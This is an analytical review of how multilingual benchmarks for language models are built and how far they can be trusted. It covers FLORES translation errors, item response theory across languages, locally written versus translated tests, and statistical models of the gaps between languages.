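| Correct sentences, of 50 | 27 | 34 | 1 | 12 |
| Critical errors | 0 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
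| Quality score by sentence | 70% | 76% | 40% | 64% |
| Quality score by word | 94% | 83% | 71% | 86% |

Goyal and colleagues had not published the exact formula behind their 90% threshold, so Taguchi and colleagues made two of their own. The first gives a sentence three points if it is correct, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one. It is strict, since a text with one minor error in every sentence would score only 67%. The second divides the number of errors, weighted by severity, by the number of words, and Asante Twi passes under that formula.

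So the study does not prove that all four languages missed the original standard, but Jinghpaw almost certainly did. In one sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. The Jinghpaw version has people moving sideways and tidying up the houses that block the road. The faults in South Azerbaijani were milder. The most common was spelling, often a missing invisible character that separates a word from its ending, and writers of the language differ in how they spell such words.

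The checkers also found many of the English sentences too specialised. Jinghpaw has no accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, a net point in tennis or spring, a season that doesn't occur where its speakers live. The Japanese checker did not know what a co-driver was. A low score on such a sentence may mean only that the system and the translator invented different expressions.

Taguchi and colleagues suspected that systems could also earn points by copying names. To test this, they replaced each translation with only the sentence's English names and the word "dummy" repeated 50 times, which avoided the penalty for short output. The average BLEU was 0.29, which they call a weakness of the test. But the score is close to zero, since the scale must be 0 to 100 given that almost every word of the output was filler. The filler also makes the experiment a poor guide to how much copied names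 add to the score of a full translation.

In their last and more worrying experiment, they further trained a small Meta translation model on Jinghpaw folk tales, dictionary examples and filtered web text, and tested it from Jinghpaw into English. Its BLEU rose from 2.3 to 12.9 on other folk tales and from 17.4 to 23.4 on dialogues from a language textbook, but fell from 12.8 to 6.9 on FLORES+. The gain on folk tales is unsurprising, since the training data included folk tales. But the dialogues were new to the model in both style and content, and a developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the version that translated them better.

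### Corrections since 2022

A linguist who checked part of the Yoruba text for *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks. Abdulmumin and colleagues corrected the text in four African languages. The table gives the share of sentences they changed in each of the two public parts of FLORES.

| | First part (997 sentences) | Second part (1,012 sentences) |
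|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not corrected | 8.2% |

The two Hausa figures differ so much that either different translators did the two parts or the reviewers read one more carefully than the other. In the first part, the Hausa text translated "Planned Parenthood" as "planned parents". Many odd word choices matched those of Google Translate, but few whole sentences did, so Abdulmumin and colleagues only suspect machine translation. The isiZulu text translated the name of the London street Whitehall as "white wall".

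They also list complaints from users of FLORES. Three concerned the Mesopotamian, Najdi and Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic versions, which were almost identical to the Standard Arabic text. Translators had made these versions by adapting that text, so some of the similarity was planned. A good score on them may still be weak evidence of how well a system handles the dialect people speak.

Dale and colleagues summarise two further repairs made in 2025. Revisers changed two thirds of the sentences in Norwegian Bokmål, mainly to remove English-sounding phrases, and 36% in Standard Moroccan Tamazight. Scores fell in Norwegian, because machine translations also tend to follow the English closely, and rose in Tamazight. As with XNLI, faulty translations can hide or create a gap between languages.

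WMT now forbids people who contribute new languages from even looking at machine translations, with rare exceptions. OLDI's *Papers* list, which runs to 2025, includes no correction for any of the four languages that Taguchi and colleagues checked.

### Other tests built on the same sentences

Belebele, which Meta researchers published in 2023, turns FLORES into a reading test. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 short passages from FLORES-200, in 122 combinations of language and script. People wrote the questions and the four possible answers in English, and translators put them into the other languages. The model only has to choose an answer, so Belebele measures reading without the problems of scoring a translation. But if the translator of a passage left out the fact needed to answer a question, the model can only guess. Belebele includes Jinghpaw, and Taguchi and colleagues'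 checker found missing information in 20 of 50 Jinghpaw sentences.

Researchers also use FLORES to measure tokenizer fertility and to compare a model's internal representations of a sentence in English and in another language. The same omissions would distort both measurements. A Jinghpaw translation with half its content missing needs fewer tokens, which makes the tokenizer look better than it is. The model's representation of that translation also differs from its representation of the English sentence, even if the model understands both perfectly.

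Some studies use FLORES to test methods of evaluating translations. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) compares programs that rate translations without a reference, and treats high ratings for the FLORES-200 translations as a sign of reliability. A program that correctly gave the Jinghpaw text a low rating would seem less reliable by this standard. *XQ-MEval* also treats the original FLORES translations as error-free, although the Japanese checker found fault with 16 of 50. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) similarly uses 1,212 of the English and Greek sentence pairs as correct versions to compare with deliberately damaged ones.

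OLDI's *Related projects* lists FLEURS, a speech version of FLORES in 102 languages, and a version in American Sign Language. For *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), volunteers translated FLORES+ sentences into Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy, each using their usual spelling.

A model that does badly in Jinghpaw on translation, on Belebele and in its internal representations may therefore seem to fail three separate tests, even though part of the evidence comes from the same faulty text. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they use different sources.

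### Leakage and newer tests

The English sentences were on the web before FLORES existed, and 2,009 of them are now public in every FLORES language. Goyal and colleagues kept the other 992 on a server that scores systems without revealing the text, but most studies use the public ones. Some developers have trained on these directly, including those of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from 2022 whose training tasks included FLORES-200. For most of today's models, nobody outside the company knows whether the training data included the public sentences.

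Leakage could distort the gap in either direction. Memorising translations raises a model's score more in a low-resource language than in French, where it would have done well anyway, so the gap shrinks. If the model was trained on only the English text, only translation into English benefits. On Belebele, a model that has memorised the English passage might answer a question about the Jinghpaw version even if it can barely process Jinghpaw.

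The main successor to FLORES is *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025). Instead of taking text from the web, it had linguists write new paragraphs in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. The texts include dialogue, social media posts, instructions and fiction, and the writers also translated their texts into English. A translator can start from any of these languages, which helps where few people know English well. For example, people who speak both Guarani and Spanish are much easier to find than people who speak both Guarani and English.

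The first version of BOUQuET had 1,750 sentences. According to Meta's *BOUQuET* page, the set now also includes texts written in Egyptian Arabic and covers English and 266 other combinations of language and script. It comes with human ratings of machine translations in 159 translation directions, according to WMT. These ratings could help train better metrics for neglected languages.

BOUQuET's texts were new, so no model could have seen them before their release, but those that are now public can leak into training data, as FLORES did. Andrews and colleagues planned to keep 522 sentences hidden at first. They wrote the sentences to be easy enough for volunteers to translate, so strong systems may reach a ceiling sooner. The source texts are not only in English, but the Jinghpaw and Yoruba versions are still translations.

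WMT24++, which Google manages, is another alternative to FLORES. It has 998 paragraph-length English texts from literature, news, social media and speech, translated into 54 languages. Contributors have since added six varieties of Romansh. Its texts are closer than those in FLORES to what people ask a chatbot to translate, but it covers about a quarter as many languages.

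## Do translated questions measure the same thing in every language?

Even a translation without mistakes can make a question harder or easier. For example, a problem about baseball averages is easier for people who grew up with baseball. Educational researchers studied this effect in translated aptitude tests and international school tests such as PISA long before language models existed, and their methods can also be applied to models.

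### Ability and difficulty

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability on the same scale in every group that takes it. Two people of equal ability then have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever language they read it in. A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder or easier in one language than the overall scores in that language would predict.

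The simplest formula for the chance of a correct answer has one parameter for each question, its difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in English and 0 in Swahili, and two questions each have a difficulty of 0. The model should get each question right 73% of the time in English and 50% in Swahili, a gap of 23 points. If it gets the second question right only 27% of the time in Swahili, that question is one unit harder in Swahili. The average gap across the two questions is then 35 points, 12 of which come from the shift in difficulty. If the second question were instead one unit easier in Swahili,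 the average gap would shrink to 12 points.

### How many questions shift

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open-weight models on the 250 MGSM problems in 11 languages and on 400 Global-MMLU questions in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so they were much smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots.

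Dhar and colleagues estimated ability and difficulty separately in each language, so each language has a scale with its own zero, and a difficulty of 1 in Swahili need not equal a difficulty of 1 in English. To line up the scales, they used anchor questions, the quarter of the test whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. If the anchors are on average 0.5 units harder on the Swahili scale than on the English one, they subtract 0.5 from the Swahili difficulty of each of the other questions. Any remaining difference between a question's Swahili and English difficulties counts as a shift in that question.

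On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the questions shifted significantly relative to English, ranging from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. On Global-MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with 21% to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69% in Swahili. These percentages exclude the anchor questions. MGSM had 63 anchors, so 48.3% of the remaining 187 questions is about 90, or 36% of the whole test.

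Across both tests, the average shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. This average does not account for whether questions become easier or harder. If as many become easier as become harder, the total score may hardly change, so the share of shifted questions is not enough to tell how wrong a measured language gap is.

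The anchor method also can't detect a problem that affects all questions equally. If clumsy translation made every Swahili question one unit harder, the anchors would be harder too, and the method would count all of the added difficulty as lower model ability in Swahili.

### Faulty translation or uneven training

Dhar and colleagues describe the shifts as a result of translation and suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions. But a model's training could produce the same pattern. If a model was trained on a lot of Swahili text about religion and farming but almost none about statistics, a perfectly translated statistics question would be harder for it than its overall Swahili score predicts. Removing that question would hide a real weakness, while keeping a badly translated one would lower the model's score because of a translator's mistake.

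The design does not separate these two causes. Fluent Swahili speakers who know the subject could help separate them by answering the shifted questions in both languages. If they also do worse in Swahili, the translation is probably at fault. Global-MMLU has professional translations for all six languages in which its questions were used, so unedited machine translation probably doesn't explain the high Swahili figure.

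Guessing may be part of the reason. If small models guess at most of the Swahili questions, they will get about 25% of both the easy and the hard ones right. The formula has no term for guessing, so it would give all these questions about the same difficulty. The easy questions would then seem harder than in English, and the hard ones easier. Guessing can't explain the 63% on MGSM, where the models had to write a number.

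The order of questions from easy to hard was more stable across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, and Dhar and colleagues consider scientific questions the more reliable choice. Yet 45.1% of the questions in science, technology and mathematics shifted, the most of any subject group, compared with 23.5% in the humanities. Both results can be true if scientific questions differ so much in difficulty that even large shifts seldom change their order. Science is therefore not necessarily the safer subject for measuring the size of a gap between languages.

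The shifts matter less for ranking models. Dhar and colleagues selected half the questions based on their difficulty in one language, then used them to rank new models in another. The ranking was close to the one from the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global-MMLU (1 would mean identical rankings).

### Translated MMLU and local tests in northern Europe

Another way to check a translated test is to compare it with one written locally. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models machine-translated MMLU questions and locally written questions in five Nordic and Baltic languages, which made seven pairs of tests. The table shows how closely the model rankings from the two tests in each pair matched.

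| Locally written test | Language | Rank agreement | Added share of variation explained | Evidence of added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and medical licensing exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8% | robust |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4% | robust |
| Mixed local exams | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | robust |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1% | robust |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9% | marginal |
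| Mixed local exams | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5% | none |

Rank agreement is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 22 of these pairs in opposite orders, and 0.51 means about 100.

High agreement alone proves little, because the models ranged from under 1.7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score in the same language on Belebele, the reading test built on FLORES. They then added the translated MMLU score as a predictor and measured how much more of the variation between models the prediction explained.

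They called the added value robust if it passed three checks. The improvement had to be statistically significant, the estimated effect of the MMLU score had to stay clearly above zero when they resampled the models, and the effect had to remain positive and significant after they removed any one of 17 model families. Four pairs passed all three. The Danish citizenship tests and the Estonian mixed exams were marginal because they passed the first check but not both of the others. The Danish result was no longer significant without the Llama models.

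A translated test may be a good guide even if adding it explains little more of the variation. For the Estonian school exams, model size and Belebele already explained 95.4% of the variation, so MMLU had little left to add. Belebele is also a translated test, so the absence of an effect for facts about Sweden shows only that translated MMLU adds nothing clear to what Belebele and model size already explain.

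The Swedish facts test is mostly about local people and events, which MMLU does not cover. It is also the only one of the seven tests in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, so Thellmann and colleagues can't tell whether the content or the format caused the low agreement. The Danish tests suggest that the format matters. About 95% of their questions need local knowledge, compared with 98% of the Swedish ones, but they are multiple-choice and their rank agreement was 0.82. However, translated MMLU did very little to improve predictions of the Danish scores. Asking the same Swedish questions with answer options would help separate the effects of content and format.

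The ranking of all 29 models may be too optimistic a guide for someone choosing among the best ones. Both tests had the same five best models in the first three pairs of the table, but shared only three of the five in the last three pairs. These results show whether translated MMLU can identify the better model for Swedish, but they don't measure a language gap, because a model could keep its rank while being much worse in Swedish than in English.

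### What locally written tests contain

The mixed Estonian and Lithuanian exams come from INCLUDE, the test that Anthropic added to its reports in 2026. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages. The exams are for school, university, professional qualifications, and driving and boating licences. About 40% of the questions came from existing collections, and native speakers checked those from new sources. Most testers use a smaller version with at most 550 questions per language.

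These questions reveal weaknesses that a translated American exam would miss. GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Greek overall but 54.1% on medical licensing questions. In Persian, it scored over 66% in geography and sociology but 43.2% on professional certification exams. Such differences can also arise because some subjects are harder. History allows a fairer comparison, because many countries have separate exams on their own history and on world history. GPT-4o did better on world history than on local history in all the languages with both kinds of exam except Telugu.

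Even when a test is written locally, its scoring can produce a gap between languages. When Romanou and colleagues raised the maximum reply length from 50 tokens to 512, GPT-4o's score rose by 3.1% on average, but by 17.2% in Uzbek and 13.1% in Armenian. In these two languages, the model often explained the context before giving its answer, and the shorter limit cut it off.

*AfroBench* (2023), by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages and reports results for models from 2024. Some of the material is local, such as tweets, news articles and Nigerian reading exams. One task is to restore missing tone marks and accents in languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Wolof, an everyday problem that translations of English tests don't cover. Another task includes a Yoruba tweet that insults Igbo people as a group. Gemini 1.5 Pro classed it as merely abusive, and recognised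 it as hate speech only after seeing solved examples.

Other parts of AfroBench are translations, including Belebele, FLORES and the African versions of MGSM and MMLU. The comparison with English relies mostly on these translations. On a subset of seven datasets, GPT-4o averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in 14 African languages, while the open-weight Gemma 2 27B averaged 80.6 and 43.5. Across the whole collection, 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets, so two languages' overall averages may come from quite different tasks.

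### Relevance without a direct gap

Local tests cover what their users need to know, but their scores can't be compared directly across languages. GPT-4o's score of 54.1% on Greek medical licensing questions should worry a Greek hospital. But if it scored 80% on an American licensing exam, nobody could tell how much of the 26-point difference came from its command of Greek, its knowledge of Greek medical rules, or the difficulty of the two exams. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that questions from local exams can't correspond exactly across languages.

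*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) combines local and translated questions in one test. Its topics come from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages, excluding those known worldwide, such as YouTube. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer, about the remaining topics. Other people reviewed the questions and tried to answer them. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English.

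The researchers could therefore compare, for example, a model's score on Swedish questions from Sweden with its score on questions translated from English into Swedish. Depending on the language, the two scores differed by up to 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other for GPT-4o, and by up to 21 and 15 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 250 questions in each set and scores around 34%, sampling noise alone would produce a difference of about 9 points in the most extreme of 30 languages, so the largest differences are probably real.

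These differences mostly cancel out when averaged over all languages, leaving a difference of less than half a point for both models. The models also ranked the same with either kind of question. But the languages ranked quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.54 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. A developer who used translated questions to decide which languages to improve first could choose the wrong ones.

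Local questions do not give the true ranking of languages either, because some sets are easier than others. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, ahead of many languages with far more text, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex. The English translations help to check how hard each set is. Bengali ranked 26th when models answered its questions in Bengali but 4th when they answered them in English, so the questions were not especially hard, and the models more likely had trouble with the language.

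In most languages, however, models did better on local questions in the local language than in English. The average advantage was 6.1 points for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Artetxe and colleagues found something similar with XNLI, where XLM-R did better in whichever language people had originally written the pairs. Which language scores higher can therefore depend on where the questions come from. Of the local questions they could answer in at least one language, even the best models answered fewer than half correctly in both, so much of their knowledge was available in only one of the two languages.

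MultiLoKo also isolates the effect of translation, because Hupkes and Bogoychev had the English questions translated both by people and by Google Translate. The topic and model stay the same, so any difference in scores must come from the translation or from noise. All 11 models scored lower on average with the machine translations, by 4.5 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for Gemini. For individual languages, the drop reached almost 22 points, although scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu tended to rise. Translation can therefore cause large errors in a single language, even though the ranking of the models hardly changes.

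Automatic scoring can make a model look worse in a language than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers. A reader who took this score at face value would conclude that English was one of Claude's worst languages.

### Which tests agree with people's preferences

If two tests disagree, people's judgements of the models might show which test is the better guide. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranked 30 models on several tests in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. It compared the results with the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The table shows the rank correlations for Chinese.

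| Chinese test | Origin of the questions | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic) | professional translation | 0.86 |
| ARC (science) | Google Translate | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exam knowledge) | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| Global-MMLU (exam knowledge) | professional translation | 0.49 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | Google Translate | 0.47 |
| XNLI (sentence understanding) | professional translation | 0.23 |

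Wu and colleagues conclude that local tests match human judgements better than translated ones, but their evidence is a single Chinese test. Across 30 models, scores on that test had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements, compared with 0.49 for a professional translation of MMLU and 0.47 for a machine translation. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 runs from about 0.43 to 0.84, which includes both of the other values, though a direct comparison could be more precise because the same models were evaluated on all the tests. The difference between the two translations is too small to show that better translation helps.

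The subject of a test seems to matter more than whether it was translated. Two translated tests, one of them machine-translated, matched the votes better than the Chinese exams did. Arithmetic and science scores also correlated strongly with the votes in the other four languages, from 0.71 to 0.85, probably because models that reason well also write answers that people like.

The votes are an imperfect standard for judging a knowledge test. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of user requests in each language in the sample that Wu and colleagues examined, and a voter may prefer a well-written answer without noticing a factual error. A test of Chinese law could be very useful to Chinese lawyers and still correlate poorly with these votes.

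### English as the reference

All the gaps above are measured against English, although it is not always a model's best language. In February 2026, *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* compared three older models with native speakers in 12 languages. One of the 40 questions begins "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes, and the question requires no specialist vocabulary or knowledge.

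Linguists adapted the questions into their native languages and changed words where a direct translation would have been ungrammatical. In Russian, for example, "was helped" became "was saved". Forty native speakers of each language answered every question three times, using one word each time, and each model did the same in 40 separate runs. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers in seven of the languages.

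| | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did clearly better in Spanish and Italian than in English. GPT-4o also scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far fewer speakers and much less text. Grok-3 did about equally well in English, Spanish and Italian, and worse in Catalan. The result is narrow because the test repeats the same 40 questions, all of one kind. The models also had to answer in one word, without the reasoning that many newer models do first by default.

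Languages close to Spanish did better in all three models, while closeness to English mattered less or was associated with lower accuracy. But the researchers chose Spanish as a reference after seeing that models did best in it, and 12 languages are too few to separate closeness to Spanish from other advantages those languages share.

People in the study scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages, so the adapted questions were about equally easy everywhere. Poor translation therefore can't explain why the models scored only 51% to 59% in Japanese, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Dhar and colleagues' results have no such human comparison.

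*One ruler to measure them all* (March 2025) also found English behind other languages, on a very different task. It tested how well models could find and combine pieces of information in long artificial texts in 26 languages. Polish came first and English sixth. The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages grew as the texts lengthened from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a test with short questions could miss much of the gap someone would see when asking about a long report.

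A token holds more text in some languages than in others. According to the summary in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, English fell even further behind when the comparison used equal amounts of information instead of equal numbers of tokens. Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither shows that English is still behind in the strongest models of late 2026.

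Whether a model shows a gap in a language depends on what its score is compared with. In the table, GPT-4o's German score is 106% of its English score, so German shows no shortfall relative to English. But the German score is 93% of what German speakers achieve on the same questions, and the English score is 87% of what English speakers achieve. A human baseline in each language would show both shortfalls and also reveal questions that translation has made harder. Collecting these baselines is expensive, though, and for specialised questions they depend on who takes the test. A medical exam baseline would be much higher if doctors took the exam than if the general public did.

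## What explains the gap: statistical studies and training experiments

A language's average score depends on how well models handle the language, which tests cover it, and which models took those tests. Researchers use statistical studies to try to separate these influences and identify which kinds of language tend to get low scores. To find a cause, they need an experiment in which they change something, such as the training text, and measure the effect.

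### Separating the language from the test

Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, treat every score as a sum:

score = overall average + language effect + test effect + model effect + error

The table shows how this works with invented scores, averaged over several models.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average | Estimate for a typical test |
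|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 92 | 62 | 77 | 77 |
| Hindi | 86 | 56 | 71 | 71 |
| Haitian Creole | 80 | none | 80 | 65 |

Haitian Creole has the highest plain average only because nobody has given models the hard test in that language. On the easy test, models score 12 points lower in Haitian Creole than in French, so the method estimates the same gap on a typical test.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to 1,364 published scores from MEGA, a 2023 collection of results for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole was in the top ten by plain average and fell to 34th after the adjustment. It appears only in XCOPA, a common-sense test with two answer options, on which GPT-4 scored 99.6% in English. Even 34th may be too high, because the method assumes that a language lowers a model's score by the same number of points on every test. Guessing alone earns 50% on XCOPA,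 which leaves less room for a gap.

The language rankings were fairly stable. Their rank correlation was 0.87 with rankings from XTREME-R and 0.79 with those from a collection of tests that combine text and images.

To compare models, Hu and colleagues define a language's performance potential on a test as the score an average model would get, which is the sum above without the model effect and the error. The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by this potential. A ratio of 1.2 means the model did 20% better than the average model in that language on that test. The coefficient of variation of these ratios measures how uneven a model's performance is. GPT-4 had a higher average ratio than two much older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, but its ratios were more uneven. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones were stronger and more even.

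### A fairness standard set by existing models

Hu and colleagues consider equal scores an unrealistic goal while languages have such unequal resources. They instead propose a standard of equal opportunity, under which a model is fair if it performs as well in every language as present resources allow.

One objection is that this builds past neglect into the standard. Suppose an average model scores 75 in English and 30 in Yoruba because developers have collected little Yoruba text. A new model that scores 90 and 36 has a ratio of 1.2 in both languages, so it counts as perfectly fair, although the gap has grown from 45 points to 54. A model that scores 90 and 60 has ratios of 1.2 and 2.0, so it counts as less fair, although it is just as good in English and 24 points better in Yoruba.

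One defence of the standard is that a small developer can't train on text that doesn't exist, and the ratio shows whether its model does worse in Yoruba than other models do. This defence is weaker for large companies, which can pay people to write or record more Yoruba.

The calculation also uses no information about resources. A language's potential is the average that the models in the sample achieved, so it would be low if every developer had ignored the language, even if plenty of text were available. The ratio is therefore best read as a comparison with competing models. Hu and colleagues also publish each language's adjusted score, which does show this neglect, and the two figures should be read together. They acknowledge that they have not shown that a model that is more even by their measure is fairer to its users.

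### How much language features predict

In *DEPART* (May 2026), Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India used a similar model to find out how much of the difference between languages one could predict without testing them. They object that the Gini coefficient and similar indices give good scores to uniformly bad models, can make large gaps look small, and don't show whether a gap comes from the language, the test or the model. For example, Qwen3.5-122B had the lowest Gini coefficient on the knowledge tests, but its best and worst languages were on average about 27 points apart.

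The researchers tested their seven models in 63 languages and first checked that the gaps were not just noise. The same languages tended to be hard for different models, with a median agreement of about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then estimated how far a language typically deviates from the average after accounting for the test and the model. They next added six features of each language: its resource class, script, family, and distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The table gives the deviations in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets. The reasoning tests include arithmetic, common sense and the reading test Belebele.

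| | Knowledge tests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation of a language | 7.8 (6.4 to 9.2) | 8.8 (7.2 to 10.7) |
| Typical deviation left after adding the features | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Share of variance between languages explained | 79% (57% to 93%) | 92% (73% to 99%) |

Because variance is the square of the typical deviation, features can explain a high percentage of the variance and still leave large deviations unexplained. On the knowledge tests, they explain 79% of the variance, but the typical deviation that remains is almost half the original. "Explained" means only that the features help predict the scores, which doesn't show that they cause them. Related languages often have similar amounts of text on the web, so a whole family may score low because it lacks text rather than because of its grammar.

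Some models were also about 5 points better or worse in a particular language than all the measured features would predict. Uppadhyay and colleagues think this is due to undisclosed training data. Hu and colleagues' sum has no term for particular pairings of model and language, so if a company trained a model specially for Tamil, its advantage in Tamil would count as error.

### Many categories for 63 languages

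Script and family are categorical features, so each script and each family needs its own coefficient, except for one baseline of each. The more coefficients a model has, the more easily it can fit chance differences. *DEPART* gives inconsistent counts of these categories. One passage gives 7 scripts and 8 families, a table gives 15 and 17, and a glossary gives about 18 and 19. With the four numerical features, that makes 17, 34 or about 39 coefficients for 63 languages.

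In an ordinary regression, meaningless features would on average explain a share of the variance equal to the number of coefficients divided by 62, which here is 27%, 55% or 63%. The Bayesian method in *DEPART* corrects for much of this because it accounts for the uncertainty in each coefficient. The 79% and 92% are therefore probably not just luck, but the wide intervals matter as much as the figures.

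The correction works badly when a category contains only one language. The category's coefficient can then match that language exactly, and we can't tell from the data whether the script matters or the language is unusual for some other reason. This happened in a third group of tests, on translation and summarising, which covered 12 South Asian languages written in ten scripts. Nine of those scripts were each used by only one language. Adding the features increased the unexplained deviation from 1.4 points to 30.4, an absurd result that Uppadhyay and colleagues left out of their main analysis. The main groups have more languages per category, so the problem should be milder there.

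As a further check, the researchers trained a different kind of program on the same data, leaving out one language from each test, and used it to predict the missing scores. Its predictions were off by an average of 4.0 points on knowledge tests and 6.9 on reasoning tests. But the training data still included the language's scores on other tests, so the program could predict a low score for a language with low scores elsewhere. The researchers also didn't compare it with a simpler method, such as taking the language's average on the other tests. Removing a language from every test and predicting its scores from its features alone would be a much better check.

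### Similarity to English inside the model

A model processes a sentence in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called internal representations. In a later step, Uppadhyay and colleagues added a measure of how closely a model's representations of translated FLORES sentences resemble those of the English originals. They used the representations from the middle layer, which tend to depend least on the language of the text.

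This similarity was the best single predictor. When it was one standard deviation higher, scores were 6.5 points higher on knowledge tests (5.1 to 7.9) and 9.4 points higher on reasoning tests (7.4 to 11.6). The 79% and 92% come from the earlier step, which did not use this similarity, although one passage in *DEPART* lists it among the features behind those figures.

Similarity and scores could be correlated because more training text in a language raises both. The results fit this explanation. On reasoning tests, one standard deviation of resource class was associated with a difference of 5.7 points before the researchers added similarity to the analysis and 3.7 points afterwards, so the two features partly carry the same information. Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to represent other languages more like English, but it would take an experiment to find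 out whether this raises scores.

*Language Ranker* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the similarity between a model's representations of English and of another language as a measure, without any test questions. The study took 2,000 sentences in each of 94 languages, together with English translations. For each pair, it compared the model's representations of the last token in five layers, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. For Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, the average was 0.737 in French, 0.723 in German, 0.552 in Chinese and 0.236 in Kannada, a language of southern India. The method is quick and works for any language with some translated sentences, including many that have no exam.

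Li and colleagues compared their measure with scores on translated MMLU, using 100 questions per language. The results reveal a serious weakness.

| | Similarity of German to English | MMLU in German | MMLU in Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.723 | 25% | 21% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.719 | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.805 | 27% | 19% |

Llama 2 did no better than guessing in German or Kannada, although its similarity to English was three times as high in German as in Kannada. Qwen's German was more similar to English than Gemma's, but Gemma got twice as many German questions right. So similarity may help to rank languages within a capable model, but we can't use it to tell which of two models is better in German.

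Taking English as the standard also assumes that a model handles a language well only if it represents that language the way it represents English. A model that represented Japanese differently but equally well would get a low score for Japanese. No language can rank above English either, although GPT-4o did better in Spanish than in English on the comprehension questions described earlier.

Li and colleagues reply that English is just a convenient choice and that German or French would work as well. They found that high-resource languages tend to resemble one another, with a similarity of 0.68 between Italian and French in Gemma 7B, while low-resource languages are less similar both to them and to each other. This supports the claim that the choice among high-resource languages matters little, but it doesn't show that similarity to any of them is what makes a model good at Kannada.

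### Are some languages harder in themselves?

Some languages could be harder for any model to learn, however much text it had. The languages most often suspected are those that pack a lot of grammar into each word, such as isiZulu. They have many forms of each word, so a model sees each form less often. A survey by Shani and colleagues describes a 2018 study by Cotterell and colleagues, which found that models did worse in languages with richer word forms. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers replaced each word with its dictionary form.

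Later studies suggest that complex word forms are not the main problem. A tokenizer may cut related forms in different places, which hides the parts they share. Training sets with the same number of bytes can also hold different amounts of content, because the same text takes more bytes in Hindi than in English. When researchers corrected for both, the richness of a language's word forms predicted model performance much less well. Shani and colleagues conclude that gaps come mostly from design choices, including tokenizers, the amount of data per language and the number of languages that share one model.

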